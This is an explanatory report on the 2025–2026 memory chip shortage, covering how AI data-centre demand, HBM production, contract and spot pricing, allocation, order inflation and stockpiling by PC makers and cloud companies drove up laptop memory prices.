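# How panic buying of memory chips and laptop price rises spread the 2025–2026 memory shortage into consumer PCs

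## PC memory and the shortage that began in 2025

The 2025–2026 memory shortage is a worldwide shortage of the chips that computers use to hold data. It began in autumn 2025, when companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) ordered more memory than chip makers could produce, and other buyers had to pay more for what was left. By September 2026 the memory in a laptop cost about six times its mid-2025 price, and PC makers had raised their prices.

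### The memory in a PC and who makes it

A PC's working memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), chips that hold the programs and files in use. A DRAM cell stores a bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. DDR5 is the current DRAM standard for PCs and servers, and many older machines still use its predecessor, DDR4.

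Many laptops carry their DRAM on SO-DIMMs, small circuit boards that the owner can replace with higher-capacity ones. In thin models, the manufacturer usually solders the chips to the main board, so the buyer has to choose the amount of memory at purchase. Soldered memory is mostly LPDDR5X, a low-power type that phones also use. Files go on a solid-state drive (SSD), which stores them in NAND, a flash memory that keeps its contents without power.

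Servers use DDR5 too, on larger boards called RDIMMs. AI processors need faster memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips placed next to the processor. Ordinary laptops contain neither, but the DRAM chips for both are made in the same factories as laptop memory.

Those factories, or fabs, print hundreds of chips at a time on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, then cut the wafer up. The chip makers mount some of the chips on boards themselves and sell others to module makers such as Kingston and Adata, which supply shops, distributors and system builders. System builders assemble PCs from bought parts, and include small firms such as Germany's Schenker as well as brands such as Asus. Micron, one of the chip makers, also sold modules to consumers under the name Crucial. In December 2025 it announced that it would give up that business to support "larger, strategic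 customers" (Fleischer, 2026, *How AI Broke the Memory Market*).

### Three chip makers and their factories

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026 they took 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6% of DRAM revenue, according to figures from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Together they took 87% of the quarter's $192.6 billion in revenue. Counterpoint, another research firm, reported nearly the same shares and put China's CXMT, the fourth-largest maker, at 9%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

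Revenue shares overstate the output of companies that sell more expensive products, but the ranking is the same by forecast wafer capacity. The research firm Omdia forecast a 2026 capacity of 8.175 million DRAM wafers for Samsung, 6.66 million for SK Hynix and 3.66 million for Micron, as Money Today (2026) reported.

Earlier slumps produced this concentration. One maker's DRAM works much like another's, so the makers compete on cost, and a fab costs nearly as much to run in a bad year as in a good one. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron bought Elpida in 2013. A new entrant would have to invest on the scale of the remaining three. TrendForce (2025) expected SK Hynix to spend $20.5 billion in 2026 and Samsung $20 billion. CXMT is the only sizable challenger. Its revenue nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM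 industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond are also growing fast, but from a small base and largely by selling the older DRAM types that the big three are phasing out.

Even spending $20 billion adds little output in the first year. In November 2025, TrendForce identified the bottleneck as cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house the machines. Samsung and SK Hynix could expand their lines slightly, but Micron had to wait for a new fab in Idaho, which TrendForce did not expect to open before 2027. Once a cleanroom is built, the manufacturer still has to install equipment and secure raw materials, and each wafer then takes months to produce. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) therefore forecast the first substantial output from the next round of fabs for 2028. Until then, manufacturers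 can get more output from existing cleanrooms by moving to finer manufacturing processes and switching lines between products less often.

### How AI servers take memory away from PCs

With the number of wafers nearly fixed, what matters to a laptop buyer is how the chip makers divide them.

AI data centres need HBM for their AI processors and ordinary DRAM for the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that organise the work. According to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网, they now install one CPU for every two AI processors, up from one for every four. Counterpoint put the DRAM for each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks at 1.5 terabytes, more than ninety times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Nvidia may get less than that. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that the company decided to halve the capacity of the memory modules in its Vera Rubin units because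 it expected LPDDR5X to stay short through 2027. Manufacturers solder the same type of memory into thin laptops.

HBM uses more wafer capacity per bit than conventional DRAM. Its chips are larger for the same amount of memory because they need room for thousands of vertical connections, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack. A Micron executive said HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and that the ratio is rising, according to S&P Global (2026). TrendForce (2025) cited a higher estimate of four times.

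TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated that HBM would take 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but yield only 9% of the bits. The remaining 78% of wafers would then yield 91% of the bits, or about 2.9 times as many bits per wafer as HBM. By this rough check, the Micron figure looks about right and four times looks high, at least as an average over the products now in production.

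TrendForce expects HBM's share of wafers to reach 30% by the end of 2027. Samsung's Kim Taewoo gave a similar forecast of nearly 30%, up from about 20% in 2026, and pointed out that HBM and conventional DRAM use the same wafers. If HBM goes from 20% to 30% of a fixed number of wafers, everything else falls from 80% to 70%, a loss of one eighth, and finer processes will make up part of that. 卜, in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*, therefore overstates the squeeze on conventional DRAM in concluding from Kim's remarks that it could be two to three times as large as the shift in wafer share. The factor of three means that the industry gives up about three gigabytes of conventional memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains.

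HBM also competes with server memory for wafers. Chip makers decide what to put on a line by comparing what each product would earn there. In 2025 HBM earned much more. HBM3e, then the current generation, had been selling at four to five times the price of server DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025). But the big three set HBM prices once a year, while conventional DRAM prices change every quarter, and within months conventional DRAM had caught up. TrendForce estimates that since the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 RDIMMs has brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM. A maker that cuts back on HBM therefore has a strong reason to turn to server modules before PC memory. Switching from PC to server memory is also easier than switching to HBM, because PC and server memory both use DDR5 chips from the same kind of line, whereas HBM needs its own chip design and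 stacking equipment.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, estimates that HBM and RDIMMs together make up 51% of all DRAM bits produced in 2026. If HBM accounts for 9%, RDIMMs account for about 42%. Not all RDIMMs go into AI servers, since every large server uses them. Still, measured in bits, they take far more memory off the market than HBM does. PCs, phones, game consoles and cars have to share the other half, minus whatever LPDDR5X the servers use.

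Cloud companies get this memory because they can pay for it. TrendForce estimates that DRAM and NAND will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while that spending grows by 98% in the first year and 50% in the second. Contract prices for server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expects them to rise by about another 270% over 2026. That would bring them to about six times their mid-2025 level, the same multiple as for laptop memory.

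The 2027 figure calls for some caution. If total spending grows by half and memory's share rises from 47% to 68%, spending on everything else, including buildings and the non-memory part of AI processors, has to shrink by about 9%. That could happen, but it would be odd during an expansion. TrendForce had noted in July that some cloud companies were reporting negative free cash flow, and it left open whether high memory prices would curb their plans.

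NAND has followed a similar but milder course. Samsung cut its output from 4.9 million NAND wafers in 2024 to 4.68 million in 2025, and SK Hynix from 1.9 million to 1.7 million, according to Omdia data that Fleischer cites, while both companies pursued HBM and DRAM. The available NAND goes first to SSDs for servers. The NAND market has more suppliers than the DRAM market, though. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 28% of NAND revenue, SK Hynix 19%, Japan's Kioxia 15% and China's YMTC 13%, according to Counterpoint figures listed in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026). The price per bit rose about 16% that quarter, so laptop makers were paying more for drives as well as for working memory.

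### Contract price, spot price and allocation

How much the shortage affects a PC maker depends on how it buys memory. The contract price is what a chip maker and a large buyer agree on, usually for a month or a quarter. The spot price is the price of chips or modules bought outside such contracts for immediate delivery. Spot prices can change daily, and contract prices follow at the next round of talks.

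In a shortage, suppliers also ration their output among customers, a practice called allocation. A PC maker can have a contract, accept the price and still receive fewer chips than it asked for.

The largest PC brands, such as Lenovo, HP and Dell, generally buy by contract from the chip makers. Small system builders don't order enough to do this, so they buy modules from module makers or distributors at prices that follow the spot market more closely. Mid-sized firms do some of each. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, contrasts cloud companies that hold long contracts with laptop brands that buy on the spot market. The description of laptop brands fits a firm of Schenker's size better than Lenovo. TrendForce publishes separate forecasts of contract prices for PC DRAM, which would make little sense if PC brands had no contracts.

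But a quarterly contract protects the big brands only briefly. Cloud companies put supply first and accept higher prices to secure it, so other buyers have to match those prices to keep their allocation, according to a TrendForce analysis of early 2026 reported by I-Connect007. Agreements that run for several years offer more protection. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes these as increasingly common among large buyers, and some of those signed since spring 2026 include a price ceiling. By the fourth quarter, such ceilings covered nearly half of the volume buyers procured, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq.

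Late buyers may find little supply left to negotiate for. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (2026) cited unnamed industry sources who said the big three had already allocated their 2027 output, with both DRAM and HBM sold out.

### From the first price rises to October 2026

DDR4 prices rose first. Rojas reports that the price of an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip for PCs reached $27.50 in October 2026 after nineteen consecutive monthly rises, which means the rises began in April 2025. The wider surge began in autumn 2025. TrendForce's forecasts for the contract price of conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) indicate how fast it came and how badly the firm underestimated it at first.

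- On 29 October 2025, in TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), the firm raised its forecast for the fourth quarter from a rise of 8–13% to one of 18–23%.
- In mid-November the trade press reported that PC makers were stockpiling memory.
- On 26 November TrendForce (2025) put the rise for the same quarter at 45–50%.
- In February 2026 the firm lifted its forecast for the first quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. For PC DRAM alone it expected 105–110%, a quarterly record, as Fleischer notes.
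- For the third quarter TrendForce forecast a slower rise of 13–18%, according to Evertiq, on top of prices that had already multiplied.
- In September and October 2026 Schenker raised its laptop prices twice within weeks.

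## Why PC makers stockpiled memory

The reports of stockpiling in mid-November 2025 are based largely on one article. In *Memory panic buying grips tech industry as shortage extends to 2027*, published on 14 November in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, Han and Li (2025) cited unnamed market sources for the claim that brands and system vendors such as Asus and MSI were "aggressively stocking up" on memory.

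TechSpot (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *Asus, MSI, other manufacturers panic-buying RAM stocks* (2025) also reported the story, adding that companies that normally buy under contract from the chip makers had turned to the spot market as well. According to Tom's Hardware, that market usually handles small purchases, so the large buyers were pushing prices up. TechSpot expected the heavy buying to last through the fourth quarter and the shortage to run into 2027. Both sites relied on DIGITIMES, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence, which comes from unidentified sources.

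### What the companies said themselves

Tom's Hardware also reported that Asus had two months of memory in stock. That figure has a better source, the company's own earnings call, which Chen and Kuo (2025), in *ASUS AI servers near 20% of 3Q25 revenue*, date to 11 November. According to the transcript of the call (ASUS, 2025), the company had about two months of components at the end of September and nearly two more months of finished goods in retail channels, or about four months in all. Nikkei Asia's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil* (2025) loosely described all four months as memory chips, though about half of the stock was finished products.

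Asus's account on the call doesn't sound much like panic buying. An executive said the company had noticed DRAM supply tightening early in the year and had begun increasing its component stocks "well in advance". Zuhair wrote in *Memory Markets Have Entered a "Panic Buying" Phase* that Asus had only a few weeks of inventory and that nobody had anticipated the shortage, but the company's own account is better evidence. Its inventory of all goods stood at 98 days of sales, about the same as a quarter earlier, so it did not jump suddenly before October. The call doesn't show what Asus bought after that, though the executive said it would increase its stocks further if needed.

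Lenovo's chief financial officer, Winston Cheng, told Bloomberg TV on 24 November that the company was holding about 50% more components than usual, according to The Star's *Lenovo stockpiling PC memory due to 'unprecedented' AI squeeze* (2025). Lenovo had also said that it had enough memory for all of 2026. Stocks 50% above normal would last a year only if Lenovo normally held eight months' worth, so Lenovo was presumably also counting chips that suppliers had promised but not yet delivered.

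TrendForce's reports from the same weeks seem to contradict these accounts. Its *DRAM Market Bulletin* of 19 November 2025 forecast that PC makers' memory stocks would fall further because server orders were crowding out theirs. *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) added that chip makers were keeping PC makers' allocations flat or cutting them, and that PC makers were turning to module makers for the rest. Most likely, many PC makers tried to build up stocks but only some succeeded. The DIGITIMES sources described how hard companies were trying to buy memory, while TrendForce estimated how much they held.

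PC makers turned to the spot market because the alternative was to wait for a contract price. PC Gamer, also citing DIGITIMES, reported that Samsung had postponed its contract quotes until mid-November and that SK Hynix and Micron were not giving customers firm prices either.

"Panic buying" covers both order inflation and stockpiling. A PC maker inflates its orders when it asks for more chips than it needs because it expects the supplier to deliver only part of the order. This fills the chip maker's order book with demand that may later disappear. A PC maker stockpiles when it takes delivery of more chips than it currently uses and stores the rest, which leaves fewer chips on the market.

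### Order inflation and the rationing game

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) is the standard analysis of order inflation. It examines the bullwhip effect, in which companies' orders tend to swing more than their sales, and the swings grow at each step up the supply chain. At Hewlett-Packard, for example, resellers' orders for printers varied more than the resellers' sales, and the printer division's orders for chips varied more still. The paper showed that buyers who calculate correctly can produce these swings, which earlier researchers had blamed on poor judgement. It identified four causes, including one it calls the rationing game.

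In their model, a manufacturer supplies several identical retailers, which must place their orders before anyone knows how much it will produce. If total orders Q exceed output μ, the manufacturer fills the same fraction of each order, so a retailer that orders z units receives zμ/Q. Each unit a retailer is short costs it p in lost sales, and each unit left over costs it h.

If supply were unlimited, the retailer would order the quantity at which the chance of having enough equals p/(p + h). With p at 9 and h at 1, it would order enough to meet demand nine times out of ten. Lee and colleagues prove that when the manufacturer may have to ration, retailers order at least as much as they would with unlimited supply and, under mild conditions, more. Ordering slightly more than that quantity barely changes expected costs if output is ample, and it brings the retailer a larger share if output falls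 short.

Suppose a chip maker has 100 units of memory, which it divides in proportion to orders, and three builders need 50 each. If they order what they need, each gets about 33. If one builder doubles its order to 100, it gets the 50 it needs and the others get 25 each. If the other two then double their orders as well, each builder is back to about 33, but the chip maker now sees demand for 300 units when the builders need only 150.

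A builder can't avoid this by ordering honestly. The table shows what one builder receives, depending on its own order and what the other two do.

| Other builders that double their orders | Received if it orders 50 | Received if it orders 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 50 |
| One | 25 | 40 |
| Both | 20 | 33 |

Doubling its order gains the builder 13 to 17 units in every row, and it has no reason to stop there. To get 50 of the 100 units, a builder has to order as much as the other two combined, and all three can't do that at once. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that under proportional rationing there may be no set of orders that every buyer is content to keep. An order of any size above a buyer's real need can then be justified. In the model of Lee and colleagues, buyers are restrained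 by the risk that output will be ample after all and leave them with costly surplus.

If all three builders inflate their orders equally, they get the same amount of memory as if they had all ordered only what they needed. But their orders are no longer an accurate measure of demand. The share of orders that the chip maker fills drops from 67% to 33%, although neither its output nor the builders' needs have changed.

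Han and Chen (2025) reported in *Memory shortage hits 70% order fulfillment; server DRAM prices surge 50%* that large American and Chinese cloud companies were receiving about 70% of the server memory they ordered in autumn 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Server DRAM prices surge up to 50%* (2025) put the share at 35–40% for smaller PC makers and distributors. If buyers had padded their orders, the real shortfall was smaller than these percentages imply, but nobody outside the companies could tell by how much.

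DRAM buyers have inflated orders before. In *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, an article for managers from the same year as their model, Lee and colleagues describe several occasions in the 1980s when computer makers expected a DRAM shortage. They placed the same order with multiple suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the others. Hewlett-Packard later received inflated orders from its own resellers. Orders for its LaserJet III printer surged when it rationed supply, and many resellers cancelled once it lifted the limits. The excess stock and unneeded capacity cost it millions of dollars.

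In November 2025 Miin Wu, chairman of the Taiwanese memory maker Macronix, told Nikkei Asia that when supply gets tight, some customers order from several suppliers, which can lead to double booking. Wu named no customer, so this suspicion does not prove that PC makers were doing it.

There is better evidence that buyers in general behave this way. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* used records of 3,251 products over 1,370 days from a supply chain with 73 stores. It found that when the supplier ran short, stores rushed to build private stocks at the same time, which raised the study's measures of the bullwhip effect by 6–19%. That increase is modest, far below the doubling in the worked case.

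Participants in a laboratory experiment over-ordered much more. *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* (Sterman, 2020) describes a simulated supply chain in which customer demand never changed and every player knew it. Prices were constant, and each supplier had only one customer, so nobody had a reason to hoard. Even so, 22% of participants placed orders more than 25 times as large as customer demand. They began to worry that their suppliers were unreliable, and each oversized order made the next supplier look unreliable too. So the rationing game can happen without panic, but panic can make it worse.

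### Stockpiling within one quarter

A builder can also buy too much memory without exaggerating anything. Suppose it uses the same amount every week and starts a 13-week quarter with four weeks' supply in stock. If it decides to end the quarter with eight weeks' supply, it has to buy 17 weeks' worth, 13 for production and four to add to its stock. That is 31% more than usual, even though it is making no more laptops.

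The increase lasts only as long as the stock is growing. Once the builder has its eight weeks, it goes back to buying 13 weeks' worth a quarter. If it later lets the stock fall back to four weeks within one quarter, it buys only nine weeks' worth, 47% less than in the quarter when it was stockpiling. This looks like a boom followed by a slump to a chip maker that sees only orders, even though laptop production hasn't changed.

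For an individual PC maker, extra memory is a kind of insurance, because a few more weeks of chips cost little compared with an idle production line. A laptop can't ship without memory, so lacking a part that makes up a modest share of the cost holds up the whole sale. In Nikkei Asia, Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC, made the same point about phone makers, which may have processors and every other part but still can't ship without memory.

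Expected price rises were a second motive for stockpiling. Lee and colleagues also model a buyer whose supplier switches between a low and a high price. The buyer's best policy is to stock up to a high level when the price is low and to a much lower level when it is high (100 and 30 units in their example). By autumn 2025 memory prices had already risen a lot, but PC makers had good reason to think the current price was still the low one.

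Buying memory early makes sense if the expected price rise exceeds the cost of holding the goods. In November 2025, Counterpoint forecast that module prices would rise 50% through the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025). Suppose interest, storage and insurance cost a builder 5% a quarter, a guess that is probably high. Holding $1 million of memory for two quarters would cost about $100,000 and avoid $500,000 in higher prices. For a company like ASUS, whose brand business had an operating margin of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, savings on that scale are a strong reason to buy early. But the forecast could have been wrong, and a builder that stocked up just before prices fell would have been left with expensive chips.

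Buyers also have less reason to limit inflated orders when they expect prices to rise. In the rationing game, a buyer holds back because surplus units cost it money. When chips gain value faster than they cost to store, the surplus earns a profit, and a PC maker is limited mainly by its cash and credit.

Together, the two behaviours can greatly inflate an order. A builder that wants 17 weeks' worth of memory, and expects to receive 40% of what it orders, has to order more than 42 weeks' worth, over three times what it will use in the quarter. If the chip maker assumes the builder needs the full amount, it will greatly overestimate how many laptops the builder plans to make.

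### Why sensible purchases hurt the industry

Chip makers could not expand output much within a quarter, so any extra memory one PC maker stockpiled left less for other buyers. If chip makers deliver 13 weeks' worth of memory to PC makers as a group, the group cannot use all of it and also store four weeks' worth. The PC makers that try to stockpile will bid against each other until some give up or can't pay. Chips then sit in one company's warehouse while another company stops a production line for lack of them.

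A PC maker gains nothing by holding back on its own, because one company's restraint has almost no effect on the market price. It would still pay more later, and it would have no stock to fall back on. Sterman recalls a wartime cartoon in which a shopper with dozens of cans claims to be only "stocking up before the hoarders get here". Asus and Lenovo faced a real shortage, but their position was otherwise much like that shopper's.

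Buying early also helped cause the price rises that PC makers were trying to avoid. Early buying pushes up the spot price, which makes forecasts of further rises look right and leads other PC makers to buy early too. Expected price rises can also reduce supply, because a supplier that expects a higher price next month has a reason to sell less this month. In its bulletin of 19 November, TrendForce wrote that chip makers were hoarding too and that their inventories were at a recent low.

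### Why small builders lose most

A small PC builder without a contract has no allocation from a chip maker, so it can't inflate its orders to get a larger one. It depends on module makers and distributors, and in November 2025 the large brands were turning to them too, just as the module makers were struggling to get chips.

Because the spot market is much smaller than the contract market, a modest shift by large buyers can overwhelm it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of memory sells under contract and 10% on the spot market. If large builders move purchases worth 2% of the whole market from contract to spot, demand on the spot market rises by 20%.

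The spot price of a common DDR5 part rose from $7–8 to around $13 within about a month that autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. A memory distributor in Taiwan told Nikkei Asia that it had begun quoting prices daily because they changed between morning and afternoon. A small builder that quotes a customer a price for a laptop and buys the memory a week later risks having to absorb any increase in between. It could avoid this by holding two months of stock, as Asus did, but it would need the cash to pay for the chips long before it sold the laptops.

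Analysts expected the shortage to hurt small PC makers more than large ones. Simon Woo of BofA Securities told Nikkei Asia that large electronics makers might pay more but would get their memory, while small "white-box" companies, which assemble unbranded machines, could have trouble. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), published in December, also predicted that white-box and local PC makers would bear the greatest burden and lose market share to the largest vendors, because the large vendors had inventories and leverage with suppliers. Lenovo also saw its stockpile as an opportunity.

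Size only partly protected the big brands. One industry executive told Nikkei Asia that PC makers had treated chip makers harshly when the pandemic shortage turned into a glut, and that chip makers now saw little reason to favour them. Still, a brand with a contract is better off than a builder without one, even if it gets less memory than it wants.

### When the incentives weaken

Inflating an order helps a buyer only if larger orders bring larger deliveries. If the chip maker instead allocates its output in proportion to past purchases, and the three builders in the worked case bought equal amounts before the shortage, each gets 33 units whether it orders 50 or 500. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend allocating by past sales, and report that General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard had done so.

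But the choice of base period strongly affects how buyers behave. *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) compares fixed shares with "turn-and-earn", a system common among car makers in which a dealer's recent sales determine its next allocation. In the paper's model, retailers with fixed shares simply ordered what they wanted, while those under turn-and-earn sold more than was profitable in slack periods to earn a better allocation later. Turn-and-earn helped the supplier and hurt the retailers, and when capacity was very tight, the retailers' losses exceeded the supplier's gain.

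Allocating memory chips according to past purchases would stop PC makers from inflating their orders, but it would encourage stockpiling. If PC makers expect this year's purchases to determine next year's supply, they have a new reason to buy chips they don't need. Basing shares on purchases from before the shortage would avoid this, but it would disadvantage any PC maker that had grown since then.

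A supplier can also offer every buyer the same maximum and divide whatever the smaller orders leave unused among the rest. Lariviere and Cachon found that buyers do best under this uniform rule by ordering what they need. But in laboratory experiments described by the Zaragoza Logistics Center, subjects ordered their true demand only 45% of the time under the uniform rule, compared with less than 10% under proportional rationing. The rule makes sense for three equal builders, but a chip maker seems unlikely to offer Lenovo and a small German firm the same number of chips.

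Binding orders deter duplicate orders more than they deter padded orders to a single supplier. Lee and colleagues describe a contract in which the buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then has to take the goods. Duplicate orders become risky because the buyer can no longer cancel the ones it doesn't want. But the builder that ordered 100 units from one supplier and received 50 is happy to pay for all 50. It regrets the order only if output unexpectedly rises and all 100 arrive, which was unlikely in November 2025, when chip makers' output for 2026 was nearly sold out.

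More openness about supply has mixed effects. Lee and colleagues argue that sharing capacity figures calms buyers who fear an imaginary shortage, but they admit that it can't determine who goes without in a real one. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, analyzed a case where retailers who learned of delivery delays in real time inflated their orders at once, which made the shortage worse. When the news reached them more slowly, the supplier had time to increase production before they overreacted.

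The chip makers probably did not allocate memory purely in proportion to orders. TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Nov. 2025* (2025) reported that they had settled most of their 2026 server memory supply based on customers' actual demand and existing partnerships. In January 2026 they also began asking buyers to name their end customers, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). Padding an order achieves less when the supplier knows more about real demand, so order inflation in PC memory was probably weaker than in the worked case.

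Better allocation rules do less to curb stockpiling, because PC makers can still buy extra memory on the spot market. They have little reason to do so once they expect prices to level off or have a price-capped supply agreement they trust.

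## How much stockpiling added to the shortage

PC makers bought more memory than they needed, but PCs use too small a share of the world's DRAM for this to explain a sixfold price rise. Stockpiling probably added noticeably to the jumps of late 2025 and early 2026, while demand from data centres caused most of the rest of the increase. Some of that data-centre demand was also stockpiling, so the two causes are hard to separate.

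### Early buying by PC brands

The most direct evidence is a TrendForce press release of 11 November 2026, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Mounting Finished-Goods Inventories Prompt Some PC OEMs to Adjust Memory Procurement Plans*. TrendForce said steep price increases had "prompted some PC brands to place orders beyond their actual requirements", but it didn't name the brands or estimate the excess. Because TrendForce tracks contract talks professionally, this is better evidence than the unnamed market sources behind the panic-buying reports of a year earlier.

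In November 2025, TrendForce attributed the surge in PC DRAM contract prices to restocking by PC makers as well as to tight supply. Its September 2026 report, *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%*, reported that rising DRAM and SSD costs had led notebook brands to secure components earlier, which pushed first-half shipments above expectations. TrendForce expected about 53% of the year's notebooks to ship in the first half, although the second half is normally busier. If the first half's usual share is 47%, which is a guess, brands shipped about 13% more in that half than the year's total would normally imply. Consumers who replaced their laptops early account for some of that increase.

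TrendForce predicted that PC makers would keep buying memory actively in the fourth quarter because they expected DRAM to stay in short supply in 2027 (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*). Six days later, TrendForce's *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027, Raising Risks of Shipment Declines* (2026) identified weaker demand caused by high costs, rather than a lack of parts, as the main risk to the notebook market in 2027. PC makers were therefore buying memory for a year in which they would probably sell fewer laptops.

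PC makers probably built the extra memory into laptops, which would explain why their memory stocks did not grow even though they were buying early. TrendForce described the stocks of large PC brands as steady at the end of December 2025, and in June 2026 it found that PC makers were using up their memory stocks faster. Its November release describes PC makers bringing forward production as well as purchases, and unsold laptops accumulating both at the makers and in North American distribution channels. 蘇 also reports that PC makers could meet fourth-quarter demand from laptops they had built or shipped to distributors in the first half. Unsold laptops tie up memory just as stockpiled chips do, but figures for memory stocks don't include them.

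Module makers show the clearest pattern of hoarding. In December 2025 they were very short of chips. By May 2026, according to TrendForce, they were hoarding stock and shifting towards specialised server memory. In June their stocks were growing because shops and distributors were buying little, yet in July TrendForce reported that they were still pressing chip makers to supply more. Since they were already struggling to sell what they had, they were probably betting on higher prices or tighter supply later.

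### Why inventory figures can mislead

It is hard to tell from a PC maker's accounts whether it stockpiled memory, because they state inventory in money and usually don't list memory separately. For example, if a PC maker holds 100,000 memory modules that cost $50 each and replaces them one for one as the price rises to $300, its inventory grows from $5 million to $30 million, even though it holds the same number of modules.

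Converting the value of inventory into days of stock helps measure stockpiling, but the result is misleading while prices are rising. For example, a builder might use one module a day, oldest first, and always keep 60 in stock. On the first day of a 90-day quarter, the price jumps from $50 to $100. During the quarter the builder uses 60 old modules and 30 new ones, at a total cost of $6,000. At the end it has 60 new modules, which also cost $6,000. The usual formula divides closing inventory by the cost of the goods used and multiplies by the length of the quarter, so it gives 90 days of stock when the builder still has only 60. If the price then stays at $100, the formula gives the correct figure again in the next quarter.

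Stocks measured in weeks also rise when sales fall. TrendForce's November release reports that PC makers' DRAM stocks had been rising by this measure since the third quarter, when notebook shipments fell by 15.8%. After a fall of that size, a stock that would have lasted eight weeks lasts 9.5. TrendForce attributes the increase to declining shipments, so it is evidence that PC makers had not reduced their purchases as fast as their sales fell, but not that they were taking in more chips than before.

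A better test would compare the gigabytes that PC makers receive with the gigabytes they ship in PCs. According to 蘇, chip makers delivered the volumes they had agreed with PC makers and module makers in 2026. If those volumes matched 2025 deliveries, and each notebook contained as much memory as before, the 9.4% fall in shipments that TrendForce expected would leave PC makers with about five weeks' worth of surplus memory by the end of the year. This estimate gives an idea of the scale, but it is probably too high because TrendForce had reported flat or reduced allocations in November 2025.

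### How much stockpiling could raise the price

HBM and server modules leave 49% of all DRAM bits for other devices. Suppose PCs use 15% of the total. If every PC maker tries to add four weeks of stock in one 13-week quarter, they will want 31% more memory than they use, which raises total DRAM demand by about 5%.

A 5% increase in demand can raise the price a lot when output is fixed. If buyers as a group cut their purchases by only about 2% for every 10% rise in price, which is another guess, the price has to rise by roughly a quarter before demand matches supply again. PC makers' attempts to stockpile are enough to push up the price, even if they don't manage to build up stocks.

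A 25% price rise would be about half of the 45–50% increase in contract prices that TrendForce estimated for the fourth quarter of 2025, so stockpiling could have contributed a lot to it. But stockpiling can't account for a sixfold increase, because PC makers would have to add another four weeks of stock every quarter to keep demand 5% higher. By the end of 2026 they would have more than four months of extra memory, and nothing in TrendForce's reports suggests stocks of that size.

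Cloud companies could have a much larger effect. Server modules take about 42% of DRAM bits, so an extra four weeks of server stock would raise total demand by about 13% in the quarter when buyers built it up. There is some evidence that they did this. In February 2026 TrendForce wrote that the largest cloud companies were accepting price rises to build inventory, and its July bulletin again described their inventories as rising. These companies bought the memory because of AI, but the modules in storage are not yet being used for it. Comparisons of "AI demand" with "hoarding" will therefore understate the effect of stockpiling if they count only PC makers as hoarders.

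### Server demand and low stocks at chip makers

The main evidence for real demand is the servers that cloud companies were trying to build. 蘇 reports that as supplies of server processors improved, cloud companies and server makers ordered more memory to go with them. Chip makers shifted production towards the smaller server modules that customers wanted, but still couldn't match the orders. If the cloud companies had mainly been hoarding memory, they could have used some of their stocks when more processors became available, and would have ordered less.

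The South Korean broker KB Securities estimated in September 2026 that the largest cloud companies would invest $1.3 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, about 60% more than in 2026, according to *库存不足10天，两大巨头告急* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. The broker expected demand for DRAM and NAND bits to exceed supply by more than ten percentage points.

KB Securities also found that Samsung and SK Hynix held less than ten days of memory stock. This alone doesn't show whether customers were using the chips or storing them, since either would empty the chip makers' warehouses. TrendForce had suggested in November 2025 that the chip makers were themselves hoarding finished memory, but stocks this low make it unlikely that they were still hoarding much. KB Securities named both companies as its top picks in the same report, so it had a reason to stress how scarce memory was, but TrendForce's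 June bulletin also described suppliers' inventories as extremely low.

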